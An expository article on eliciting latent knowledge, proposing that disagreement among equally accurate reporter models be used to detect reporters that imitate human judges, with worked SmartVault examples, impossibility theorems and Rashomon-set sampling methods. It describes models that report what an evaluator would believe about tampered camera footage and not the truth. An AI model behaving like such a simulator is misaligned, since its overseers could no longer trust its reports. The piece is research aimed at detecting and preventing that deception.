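# Using disagreement among equally accurate models to detect reporters that imitate humans

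## The two reporters and the proposal to tell them apart

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that the people asking cannot observe or check. The knowledge is "latent" because it is in the system's internal computation and may not appear in its ordinary output. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and gave its standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation. They worried that a system might learn to predict what a person would say instead of reporting what it knows, and that nobody could see the difference during training. One way to look for it is to train many such systems, all equally accurate on the questions people can answer, and study the new questions on which they disagree.

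### The SmartVault

In the example, a diamond sits in a SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates it. The core of that system is the predictor, a model that takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge whether the forecast footage looks good, and a search procedure picks the actions whose forecasts look best.

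This search favours plans that produce good footage, and the footage can look good even when the diamond is gone. A plan that swaps the stone for a fake, or puts a screen showing the room in front of the lens, is approved just like a plan that stops the thief. Extra cameras help only until some plan fools all of them. But the predictor can correctly forecast that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft only if its internal state represents the tampering, and so contains the information that the diamond is gone.

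Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output, or "head", to the predictor, called the reporter. It reads the predictor's internal state, takes a question such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and answers in human terms. To train it, people need scenes for which they are sure of the right answer. They get these by having a weak AI operate the vault, with plans that anyone can follow by watching. Some of these scenes include tampering, but only clumsy tampering that viewers notice at once. People cannot reliably label difficult scenes, so the hope is that a reporter trained on easy ones will also answer correctly in hard ones.

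### What each reporter computes

To see how that hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues work through a simple case in which the predictor reasons with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a network of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow means that one variable depends on another. Given the values of some variables, one can calculate the probability of each value of the others. The predictor fixes the first part of the video and the action sequence, then calculates probabilities for everything else, which gives it a forecast for the second part of the video. The person who labels the scenes also has a Bayes net, but with different variables. That person watches the whole video, infers the likely values of those variables, and uses them to answer questions.

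The direct translator converts everything the predictor has inferred into the human's variables. For example, the predictor might have one variable for each point in space, recording what is there, while the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The direct translator searches the points for the diamond, sets the human's variable to match, and answers from that variable.

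The human simulator uses much less from the predictor than the translator does. It takes only the first part of the video, the actions, and the forecast of the second part, then runs the human's own inference on them and gives the answer the human would reach after watching. The translator instead gives the answer the human ought to believe given the information in the predictor.

An appendix to the 2021 report restates both reporters in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules, and there the difference fits into two formulas. Humans in this toy world never see a cell. They see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain the changing counts by objects that drift, flicker or stand still. Write $P(w)$ for the probability that the predictor gives to a complete history of the cells, $w$, and let the question $q$ be whether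 a certain object is at a certain place and time. Then

$$\text{translator}(q)=\sum_w P(w)\cdot \mathbf{1}[\,w \text{ has the object's cell pattern there and then}\,]$$

$$\text{simulator}(q)=\sum_w P(w)\cdot P_H(q \mid \text{obs}(w))$$

Here the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, $\text{obs}(w)$ is the record of counts that history $w$ produces, and $P_H$ is the probability a human would give after seeing that record. In the simulator's formula, the history affects the human's judgement only through $\text{obs}(w)$, so the simulator has to treat two histories alike if they produce the same counts, however much the cells differ.

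The vault works the same way. In each scene below, the question is whether the diamond is in the room.

| Scene | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Kind of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trapdoor catches the robber | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes | Training |
| The robber walks out with the diamond | Empty pedestal | No | No | Training |
| The robber tapes a photograph over the lens in plain view and takes the diamond | A hand, tape, then a photograph | No | No | Training |
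| A plan nobody can follow keeps the diamond safe | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes | New |
| A plan nobody can follow hacks the camera, and the robber takes the diamond | Diamond on the pedestal | No | Yes | New |
| A plan nobody can follow leaves a perfect replica | Diamond on the pedestal | No | Yes | New |

The contrast between the safe diamond and the hacked camera comes from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which describes a competition for solutions that drew 197 proposals. The footage is the same in both worlds, so the simulator gives the same answer in both, while the translator gives different answers. A new scene does not by itself separate the reporters, because they still agree whenever the hard-to-follow plan does what it appears to do.

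The direct translator can also give wrong answers, because it repeats any mistakes the predictor makes about a scene. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an answer as truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the most probable value according to the system's own model of the world. The translator is honest in that sense, but it is truthful only where the predictor is right.

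### Why training does not separate them

Training adjusts a reporter to lower its loss, which measures how far its answers are from the human labels, averaged over the training scenes. Suppose every label is correct and the predictor has understood every training scene. The translator's true answer and the simulator's copy of the human's answer then both match the label. The two reporters have equal losses on every scene, so adding more scenes of the same kind cannot make their losses differ.

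Errors in the labels favour the simulator over the translator. If people misjudge 10 scenes in 10,000, the simulator reproduces the 10 mistakes and scores perfectly, while the translator is marked wrong on each. Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that when the evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions simulates the evaluator. Error-free labels remove the simulator's advantage, but training could still produce either reporter, and the same paper proves that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee the honest one. In the paper's example, a model learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if all the labels are right, the model may learn to predict either correctness or the engineer's verdict, which differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

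Christiano and colleagues mostly set label errors aside, partly because they see ways to reduce them. Trainers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong, or train an AI critic to point out what the labeller may have missed. They could also look at situations where the two reporters would answer differently, find the few training examples that push a reporter towards the imitating answer, and recheck or discard them. This last method already uses disagreement between reporters, but to clean the training data.

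Because the two reporters have the same loss, which one training produces depends on the training procedure's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to arrive at some functions rather than others that fit equally well. This bias does not necessarily favour honesty. In the Game of Life, the translator has to store the cell pattern of each object, which grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human's rules of thumb about how objects behave grow more slowly. For large enough objects, the simulator can be both simpler and faster than the translator.

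Better labels can rule out some imitators but not all. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the other viewers, and then label the scene from knowledge of what really happened. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would fail on such scenes, but Christiano and colleagues describe a stronger imitator that would pass. It makes the best inference possible with human concepts, checking every trick a human operator could have thought of. It would still miss a trick that relies on physics no human understands. The reporters that fit the labels may therefore include imitators of several strengths, alongside any translators.

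Researchers still apply the distinction to current language models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses it for models whose internal features may track the truth while their outputs are fitted to what the evaluator can observe.

### Many models that fit equally well

Statisticians knew of this kind of ambiguity long before anyone proposed a reporter. Breiman (2001) observed that many different models in a class often reach about the same minimum error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts in court but tell very different stories.

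Suppose two simple models predict whether a corner shop is open. One uses the light in the window, and the other uses the time of day. On ordinary days the light is on exactly during opening hours, so both models are right, and a record of a thousand such days gives no reason to prefer either. If the owner forgets to switch off the light one night, the first model predicts "open" and the second predicts "closed".

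Breiman's example was a regression, an equation that predicts a quantity from other measurements. With 30 measurements to choose from, there are about 140,000 ways to pick five, and usually many of the equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. He wrote out three such equations, and they differed in which measurements mattered. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, restates the consequence that a modeller cannot determine which of the many good models generated the data.

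Researchers now call the collection of good models a Rashomon set. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, found 80 in-depth papers on the subject. About a third of them were on predictive multiplicity, the fact that equally accurate models give different answers on individual inputs. Using data for predicting which criminal defendants will reoffend, *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but conflicted with its predictions for over 17% of the people. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) points out that one patient could receive a low, medium or high risk score depending on which of several equally good models the hospital had installed.

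These conflicts arise on inputs like the training data. A reporter faces a further difficulty, because the questions that matter come from situations unlike the training scenes. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but may behave differently elsewhere. They trained sets of image classifiers, language models and medical models, usually changing only the random starting weights, and then stress-tested them on, for example, pixelated images or images from a different make of camera. The models in each set had nearly the same ordinary test accuracy, but their stress-test results varied far more, sometimes ten times as much, as D'Amour (2021) recalls in *Revisiting Rashomon*.

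D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a different fault, which they illustrate with a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Those marks may carry information that is missing from the rest of the image, in which case the most accurate model has to use them. Every well-trained model would then share the fault, and comparing the models would not expose it. The same distinction applies to reporters. If the labels contain learnable errors, imitating humans lowers the loss, and all the best-fitting reporters may imitate. If the labels contain no such errors, the problem is underspecification, and the set can contain reporters of both kinds.

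All of this evidence comes from ordinary classifiers and regressions, and it does not show that separately trained reporters would divide into translators and simulators. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists as an open question how much a model's behaviour on new inputs depends on its random starting point.

### The proposal

The usual response to a Rashomon set is to average its members. D'Amour doubts that this resolves the ambiguity, because averaging contradictory causal models that fit the data equally well rarely gives the right answer, and where stress-test results vary widely, the average can do worse than the best single member. With reporters, if simulators outnumber translators, a majority vote returns the human's mistake. The proposal instead keeps the reporters separate and examines where they disagree. It has five steps, each of which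 depends on an assumption. Researchers have methods for parts of this process with ordinary classifiers, but no established method carries out all of it for reporters.

1. Define the set. Choose a class of possible reporters and a tolerance, ε, which is the extra loss a reporter may have and still count as equally accurate. The set has to contain a direct translator. The class must therefore be rich enough to express the translation, and if some labels are wrong, ε must be wide enough to forgive the translator for disagreeing with them.

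2. Sample the set. Nobody can list every neural network that fits the data, so the experimenter trains some number of reporters and hopes that they differ in the relevant way. The sample needs at least one translator and at least one simulator. An early version of this idea appeared among the competition entries: show each reporter a different random part of the predictor's internal state, in the hope that some parts would be enough for translation but not for imitation. The Alignment Research Center replied that if imitation needs much less of the state than translation does, almost every part that allows translation will allow imitation too.

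3. Find the disputed inputs. Run all the sampled reporters on new, unlabelled scenes and keep those on which their answers differ. This requires new scenes in which what happened and what a human would conclude come apart. The share of such scenes is the mix rate: if 50 of 1,000 new scenes involve tampering that no viewer could detect, and people would judge the rest correctly, the mix rate is 5%. With a mix rate of zero, translators and simulators agree everywhere and the search finds nothing of interest.

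4. Interpret the disputes. Reporters may disagree because one of them imitates a human, but also because training left them with unrelated errors, or because a question is ambiguous. To read imitation from the pattern, the experimenter needs some feature of it that the other causes do not produce.

5. Settle the disputes. Obtain trustworthy answers for a few of the disputed scenes, for instance by sending someone into the vault to test the stone, and discard the reporters that got them wrong. The answers have to come from a better source than a person watching the same footage. A viewer deceived by the hacked camera would confirm the simulator's answer, and the experimenter would then throw out the translators.

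## Which reporters count as equally accurate

The proposal's first step needs a rule for which reporters to compare. Some rules that seem reasonable exclude the direct translator before anyone examines the disagreements.

### The definition

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the class of reporters under consideration, $\hat L(f)$ the average loss of reporter $f$ on the labelled scenes, and $\hat f$ the reporter in the class with the lowest loss. For a tolerance $\varepsilon \ge 0$, the Rashomon set is

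$$\hat{R}(\varepsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal{F} : \hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\varepsilon\}$$

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models in a class whose loss is at most ε above that of the best model. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, use the same definition and say the usual tolerance is a 1–3% drop in accuracy. Suppose the loss is the share of wrong answers, the best reporter gets 1% wrong, and ε is 2%. Then the set contains every reporter in the class that gets at most 3% wrong.

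The starting point can be a model other than the best one. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure from a reference model that the analyst picks in advance, such as a flowchart that a hospital already uses to predict injury severity. They do this because the best model is unknown, and because the mathematics is simpler when the reference does not depend on the sample. No model in the class beats the best one, so a set measured from any reference in the class contains the set measured from the best model, and usually more.

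Other definitions set the tolerance differently. Semenova and colleagues also define an "anchored" set, which puts a fixed ceiling on the loss. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) uses a multiplicative tolerance instead of an additive one, admitting models whose loss is at most $(1+\varepsilon)$ times the best. This can fail badly for reporters, because if the best reporter makes no errors on the labels, any multiple of its loss is zero and only perfect scorers qualify.

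A useless reporter can also have high average accuracy. If the diamond is missing in 20 of 1,000 training scenes, a reporter that always says the diamond is there is 98% accurate. Ganesh and colleagues propose a broader definition, under which two models belong in the same set only if they perform similarly on each of several measures, with a separate threshold for each. An experimenter could use this definition to set a separate accuracy requirement for the theft scenes.

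### Training, validation and population

A reporter can score well on its training scenes by memorising their labels, so experimenters often measure loss on a validation set of labelled examples excluded from training. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), a study of explanations for traffic scenes, kept every model that reached at least 95% of the best model's validation performance. All 100 of its tree-based models passed, but only 32 of its 116 neural networks did.

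The population version of the set replaces the sample average with the expected loss over the whole training distribution. Nobody can calculate that loss exactly, and a model that belongs to the population set may be unlucky on the sample and miss the cutoff. Fisher and colleagues allow for this by widening the tolerance to

$$\varepsilon+2B\sqrt{\frac{\log(3/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure, and $B$ is the largest possible difference between two models' losses on one example. For yes-or-no answers $B$ is 1. With 1,000 scenes and a 5% chance of failure, the formula adds about 9 percentage points, far more than the tolerances people normally use. With 100,000 scenes it adds about 0.9. Fisher and colleagues themselves find the resulting intervals too wide to be practical. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) proves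 a related result for all members at once: a sufficiently widened sample set is likely to contain the entire population set.

"Population" here still means scenes that humans can judge. A larger sample of them gives a better estimate of which reporters belong to the set, but no information about how those reporters behave when tampering is invisible. Hsu and colleagues show that Rashomon sets are stable under small shifts in the data, but this stability concerns average loss. If 1 in 100 new scenes contains a theft that no viewer can detect, a human simulator loses only one percentage point of accuracy and may stay in the set, even though it is wrong about all of those thefts.

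### The Rashomon ratio

The Rashomon ratio is the size of the Rashomon set divided by the size of the whole class. If 500 of 100,000 possible reporters qualify, the ratio is 0.5%. Most classes of interest are infinite. For these, *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets* (2024) defines the ratio as the probability that a model drawn from a distribution over the class is in the set, so the ratio depends on the analyst's choice of distribution.

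Neural networks are also hard to count because different weights can compute the same function. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the output, so a layer of 10 neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements. Semenova and colleagues therefore also define a "pattern" ratio, which counts models that make the same predictions as one. This removes the duplicates, but if the labels are all correct and the analyst compares predictions only on the training scenes, the translator and the simulator also count as one model.

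### Why so many models qualify

*Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) sorts the causes into statistical, structural and procedural ones, and more data affects them differently.

Small samples and noise are statistical reasons why models can be equally accurate. With few examples, a worse model can match a better one by luck, which becomes rarer as the sample grows. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe how noise also acts indirectly. Noisy outcomes make complex models overfit, so analysts choose simpler model classes, in which a larger share of the models is good. They trained seven kinds of model on noisy loan-default data and got test accuracies between about 70% and 74%, but the models reached these scores in different ways. Scrambling one measure of debt raised the loss of a logistic regression by 23% and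 left the loss of another model unchanged.

Structural causes remain no matter how much more data of the same kind is collected. For example, a neural network's loss can have many separate low points, or the data may lack a variable that would tell two explanations apart. Parikh connects this to what economists call partial identification, where several answers fit the observable facts exactly, and treats it as a Rashomon set that stays large even at a tolerance of zero. When the labels are correct, the translator and the simulator both fit them exactly, so only a different kind of data or an extra assumption can separate the two reporters.

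Details of the training procedure, such as random starting weights, early stopping, or a model class too narrow to contain the right answer, affect how many models pass a given accuracy cutoff. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that varying the starting weights often spread the models' accuracies most widely, so fewer models fell within a fixed tolerance of the best. Varying only the order of the data, or which neurons were temporarily switched off during training, gave more similar accuracies, so more models passed. On easy image data, every model passed even at a small tolerance. A large set of passing models may therefore result only from an easy task or similar training runs, so its size is not evidence that it contains different kinds of reporter.

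### What kind of model the reporter is

The choice of class determines whether a translator is available at all. The narrowest common choice is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the predictor's internal state and answers "yes" if the total passes a threshold. Suppose two of those numbers are $d$, which is 1 if the diamond is in the room and 0 if not, and $c$, which is 1 if the camera shows a diamond and 0 if not. The probe computes $w_1 d + w_2 c$ and answers "yes" above one half. In every training scene $d$ and $c$ are equal, so infinitely many pairs of weights fit perfectly, including all those that add up to 1. When a hacked camera hides a theft, $d$ is 0 and $c$ is 1, so the total is $w_2$. A probe with $w_2=0.2$ correctly answers "no", but one with $w_2=0.8$ answers "yes". With the usual penalty on large weights, training would set both weights to 0.5, which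 puts the total for the hacked scene exactly on the threshold.

In this example, the predictor stores the answer in a form that a linear probe can read. It might instead encode the diamond's presence only in whether two signals match. A weighted sum cannot detect a match, so no linear probe would be a translator, and even perfect agreement among a thousand probes would be no evidence of honesty. The same limit can also prevent imitation, since a linear probe cannot simulate a human's verdict that requires several steps of inference from the footage unless the predictor has already computed that verdict.

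The SmartVault example uses an added head, a small network that reads the same internal state. The head can detect matches, combine many signals and search the state for the diamond. That capacity also lets it carry out more of the human's reasoning, so the class is more likely to contain both reporters.

Fine-tuned language models are an even larger class of reporters. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a new task, and a language model starts with a lot of information about how people describe and misjudge things. That information may help the reporter translate, but it also gives the reporter what it needs to simulate a human. If the predictor is the model being fine-tuned, the training may also change the internal state that the reporter is supposed to read. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) built a set of ordinary classifiers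 that count as equally accurate by fine-tuning a large pool of models from the same pre-trained weights with different random seeds, then keeping 100 whose error was at most 0.03 above the lowest in the pool. Models made this way share everything they inherited from pre-training, and if that includes a tendency to imitate people, changing the seed may not remove it.

Standard advice on choosing a class could also lead an experimenter away from the translator. Across 52 data sets, Semenova and colleagues gradually enlarged the class by allowing deeper decision trees or more complex equations. At first the lowest error fell while the Rashomon ratio grew or held steady. Then the error levelled off and the ratio fell, because the extra models were mostly bad. They suggest stopping near the point where the error levels off. But where the simulator is simpler than the translator, as it can be in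 the Game of Life, the error levels off as soon as the class can express the simulator, so an experimenter following this advice stops before the class includes the translator.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* found that high-capacity medical models disagreed less about individual patients, because they were more accurate. Greater accuracy on the labels cannot reduce disagreement between the translator and the simulator when both already fit every label.

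### The tolerance

Suppose people label 1,000 scenes and get 20 wrong in a way that a model can learn, for instance by always overlooking a thief who enters through one door. The simulator reproduces all 20 mistakes, so its training error is 0%. A translator whose predictor represents every scene correctly disagrees with those 20 labels, so its training error is 2%. Whether the translator still counts as equally accurate depends on the rule used to define the set.

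| Rule for membership | Errors allowed in 1,000 | Translator admitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1% of the best reporter | 10 | No |
| Within 2% of the best reporter | 20 | Yes |
| Within 1% of a reference reporter that makes 15 errors | 25 | Yes |
| Any multiple of the best reporter's loss | 0 | No |

At a tolerance of 1%, the experimenter could sample any number of reporters without finding this translator. The reporters that meet the tolerance might all agree on the new scenes, but only because the cutoff had removed the honest answer.

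A tolerance of 2% admits the translator, but also reporters that make any other 20 errors. There are about $3\times10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 scenes out of 1,000, and about $3\times10^{41}$ ways to choose 20. In a class flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, doubling the tolerance from 1% to 2% therefore multiplies the number of admissible patterns by roughly a billion billion, and only one of them is the translator's. About 98% of the patterns with at most 20 errors have exactly 20. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) proves more generally that, for small tolerances and large data sets, the average member of the set uses almost the whole tolerance. Training does not pick patterns at random, so these counts do not give the odds of finding a translator, but they do show how many more patterns of errors unrelated to honesty the wider tolerance admits.

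The usual methods for choosing ε do not address this problem. *Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) mentions taking the largest increase in risk that is acceptable in practice, or asking which models the data can statistically tell apart. Both methods can exclude the translator, since 20 consistent errors in 1,000 may be unacceptable to the user and easy to detect. *Horizon-Constrained Rashomon Sets for Chaotic Forecasting* (2026) found that an intermediate tolerance worked best, because a small one discarded models that were really different and a large one admitted noise. The forecasters could find that value because they could measure how useful each selection was. Doing the same for reporters would require knowing the truth in the scenes that people misjudge.

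The experimenter can instead try to estimate how many labels are wrong. If careful reviewers recheck 200 labels and find 4 mistakes, the estimate is 2%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. The estimate will be too low if the reviewers repeat some of the original labellers' mistakes. The tolerance must also cover the translator's other errors. If the predictor misunderstood 5 further scenes that people labelled correctly, the translator's error would be 2.5%, above the 2% cutoff.

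### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Friedl and colleagues prove their two theorems for models that score as well as possible, which corresponds to a tolerance of zero. They describe the situation with a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows which facts cause which others, what the model observes when it answers, and what determines its score. They call a model "robustly capable" on a set of conditions if its answers earn the highest expected score under each one.

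Friedl and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.1 that if the training labels contain learnable mistakes, every robustly capable model is a simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the model observes, the model's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. The result holds for almost all environments with one decision and one score, provided that the best way of answering changes when the probabilities of the underlying facts change, and that the answer does not influence the score by first changing the world.

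If the 20 wrong labels were instead random mistakes, no reporter could predict them in held-out scenes, and the most likely label for each scene would still be the true one. A reporter could memorise the mistakes and reach 0% training error, but this wouldn't help it on held-out scenes. Measuring loss on held-out scenes therefore removes the translator's disadvantage when the errors are random, but not when they are learnable.

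Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but makes some under other conditions. It also assumes that the training method is indifferent between robustly capable models, meaning that, for all the developers know, it may return any of them. The method may therefore return the simulator, which ties with the honest model throughout training. The theorem gives no estimate of how often this happens, and it holds without the two extra conditions of Theorem 5.1.

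Both proofs assume that the model and the developers describe the world with the same variables. This leaves out the difficulty of translating between a predictor's concepts and a human's, so the real problem may be harder than the one in the theorems.

Together, the theorems show that training score alone is not enough to pick out an honest reporter. But a translator can still belong to a Rashomon set with a positive tolerance, because Theorem 5.1 excludes it only from the models with the best possible score.

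Developers can also try to make the training method favour some reporters over others that fit equally well, which Theorem 5.2 assumes it does not do. For instance, they could penalise a feature that simulators have and translators lack, if they have identified one. Further trustworthy labels from conditions where ordinary viewers fail would separate the two reporters. Evidence from a reporter's internal workings could also help, because two reporters that give identical answers in training may compute them differently. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal computation, to get feedback that the model's answers don't provide.

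## Finding members of the set

After fixing a class and a tolerance, the experimenter needs to find reporters in that class that meet the tolerance. For a few simple classes, an algorithm can list every member of the Rashomon set, or a formula can describe all of it. For neural networks, the available methods find only part of the set. The disagreement within such a sample is a lower bound on the disagreement in the full set, because further members can add disputed inputs but cannot remove any. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) therefore ranks sampling methods by how much their models disagree at the same tolerance, with more disagreement indicating a better approximation of the set.

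### Full enumeration

A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and each possible end point is a leaf. A sparse tree has few leaves, because its loss includes a penalty for each one. TreeFARMS, an algorithm from 2022, lists every sparse tree in the Rashomon set. It rules out large parts of the space of possible trees by proving that no tree in them can meet the cutoff, and stores the remaining trees. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues ran TreeFARMS on COMPAS, a data set for predicting which criminal defendants will reoffend, and obtained more than 2 million trees.

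Suppose a reporter in the SmartVault could test only two features, whether the camera shows a diamond and whether the diamond is there. Enumeration would list both a tree that tests only the first and a tree that tests only the second, since both are right in every training scene and equally small. If the class contains a direct translator within the tolerance, enumeration will find it. But the number of possible trees grows so quickly with the number of features that the method suits only small trees over yes-or-no features.

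An additive model gives each measurement its own curve and adds up the results. No algorithm can list all such models because there are infinitely many, but researchers have approximated the set of good sparse ones with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in many dimensions. An ellipsoid also describes the set of good linear probes, and how far their answers to a new question can differ can be calculated from it with some algebra.

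### The linear case

Write a linear probe's weighted sum as the score $w^\top x$, where $x$ is the list of numbers it reads, and let it answer "yes" above zero. Let $L(w)$ be its training loss, including a penalty on large weights, and let $w^*$ be the weights that minimise it. The slope of the loss is zero at the minimum, so nearby the loss depends on its curvature:

$$L(w)\approx L(w^*)+\tfrac12\,(w-w^*)^\top H\,(w-w^*)$$

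Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ at $w^*$, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. With a tolerance of ε, the Rashomon set therefore consists of the weights for which

$$(w-w^*)^\top H\,(w-w^*)\le 2\varepsilon$$

This region is an ellipsoid centred on $w^*$. It extends furthest in the directions where the loss rises most slowly.

Changing the weights by $\delta=w-w^*$ changes the score of a new input $x$ by $\delta^\top x$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that change:

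$$|\delta^\top x|=\left|(H^{1/2}\delta)^\top(H^{-1/2}x)\right|\le\sqrt{\delta^\top H\delta}\,\sqrt{x^\top H^{-1}x}\le\sqrt{2\varepsilon\,x^\top H^{-1}x}$$

Moving the best probe's weights along $H^{-1}x$ reaches the limit. The set therefore contains probes that give opposite answers to $x$ whenever the best probe's score, $w^{*\top}x$, is closer to zero than $\sqrt{2\varepsilon\,x^\top H^{-1}x}$.

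Return to the probe that reads a camera signal $c$ and a diamond signal $d$, now coded as 1 for yes and −1 for no. In training, both equal the label. Take half the average squared error as the loss and add the ridge penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, which grows with the squares of the weights. Then

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1+\lambda & 1\\ 1 & 1+\lambda\end{pmatrix}$$

For an ordinary scene with the diamond in view, $x=(1,1)$ and $x^\top H^{-1}x=2/(2+\lambda)$. For a hacked camera that hides a theft, $x=(1,-1)$ and $x^\top H^{-1}x=2/\lambda$. The largest possible shifts in the score are

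$$\text{ordinary scene: } \pm 2\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{2+\lambda}}\qquad\qquad \text{hacked camera: } \pm 2\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda}}$$

With $\lambda=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.0025$, the best probe puts a weight of about 0.4975 on each number. It scores the ordinary scene at 0.995, and every member of the set scores that scene within about 0.07 of this value, so they all answer "yes". The best probe scores the hacked scene at exactly 0, but other members can score it anywhere from −1 to 1. One member puts all its weight on $d$ and correctly answers "no", while another puts all its weight on $c$ and answers "yes" with equal confidence.

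As before, only the sum of the two weights affects the training predictions, so the penalty alone limits how far weight can move from $c$ to $d$. A penalty 100 times smaller would make the score's range 10 times as wide, and removing the penalty would make it unlimited. Because the best probe's score on the hacked scene is zero, any positive tolerance allows both answers.

Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, applied this approach to image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, called prototypes. They froze everything except the last layer, which turns the similarities into a decision. Training that layer alone is an ordinary logistic regression whose loss has a single minimum, and they computed the ellipsoid around it. To draw a member of the set, they started at the minimum, chose a random direction, and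 moved a random fraction of the distance to the boundary. Once they had a trained network, computing the set took less than 20 minutes across 18 combinations of data set and network.

The size of the Hessian was an obstacle. With 200 bird species and 10 prototypes for each, the last layer has 400,000 weights, so the Hessian has 160 billion entries. Donnelly and colleagues let each prototype count only towards its own species, which left 2,000 weights and 4 million entries. They could then also check whether any model in the set ignored a given prototype, by intersecting the ellipsoid with the plane where that prototype's weight is zero. The same test could check whether a probe can be accurate without using the camera signal, if the experimenter knows which number carries that signal.

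The ellipsoid contains only classifiers that differ in the layer the experimenter leaves free, so it contains none that process the image differently in earlier layers. For a logistic regression, the ellipsoid is also an approximation that becomes less accurate further from the minimum.

### Retraining

The most common method works for any model class. The experimenter trains many models, changing something each time, and keeps those whose loss on held-out data is within ε of the best. The change may be a new random seed, a different sample of the training data, or a different selection of input features. Every candidate requires a full training run, and many miss the cutoff. In *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration*, fewer than 3% of retrained networks met a tight tolerance of 0.004.

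Retraining finds the models that training tends to produce, which may be a small and unrepresentative part of the set. The two-feature probe is an extreme case because its loss has a single minimum, so every seed gives the same weights and a score of 0 on the hacked scene. Bootstrapping, which draws a new training set at random from the old one and allows repeats, doesn't help because the two features match in every possible sample.

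Hiding features does help in this example, where the two signals are already separate numbers. A probe that sees only the camera signal learns to imitate the human, and one that sees only the diamond signal learns to translate. With the values used above, each probe's loss is about 0.00246 above the minimum, just inside the tolerance. In a real predictor, each number may mix both signals, and hiding some of the numbers would then not isolate either one.

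### Adversarial weight perturbation

Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, proposed searching for disagreement directly. Their method, adversarial weight perturbation, changes a trained model's weights to push its answer on a chosen input as far as the tolerance allows:

1. Start from a trained model within the tolerance.
2. Choose an input and one of its possible answers.
3. Change the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the model's score for that answer on that input.
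4. Stop when the loss on the labelled data reaches the cutoff, and record the score.
5. Go back to the original model and repeat for every other answer and input.

With $n$ inputs and $c$ possible answers, this takes $n\times c$ runs. One of the data sets in *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration* has 7,541 test records and two answers, which would require 15,082 runs. The study did not use the method on its two largest data sets because it would have needed too many runs.

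Hsu and Calmon prove that for each input, at most $c$ members of the set are enough to capture the full spread of scores, even if the set is infinite. For a yes-or-no question, these are the member with the highest score for "yes" and the one with the lowest. Small steps from one starting model may not reach both members, because a neural network's set may have several separate regions and the method stops at the edge of the region where it began.

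In the two-feature example, the method finds the highest and lowest scores that members of the set give the hacked scene. The direction that most increases this score, $(1,-1)$, also leaves the training predictions unchanged. The steps therefore go straight to the edge of the ellipsoid, where the score is 1, and a run for the opposite answer ends at −1.

### Dropout at inference

Dropout usually switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration* applies it to a trained network to generate new models without computing gradients or retraining. Standard dropout multiplies each weight by 0 with probability $p$ and by 1 otherwise. Gaussian dropout multiplies each weight by a random number with mean 1 and variance $\alpha$. Each draw gives a new model, and the experimenter keeps the models whose loss is within the tolerance.

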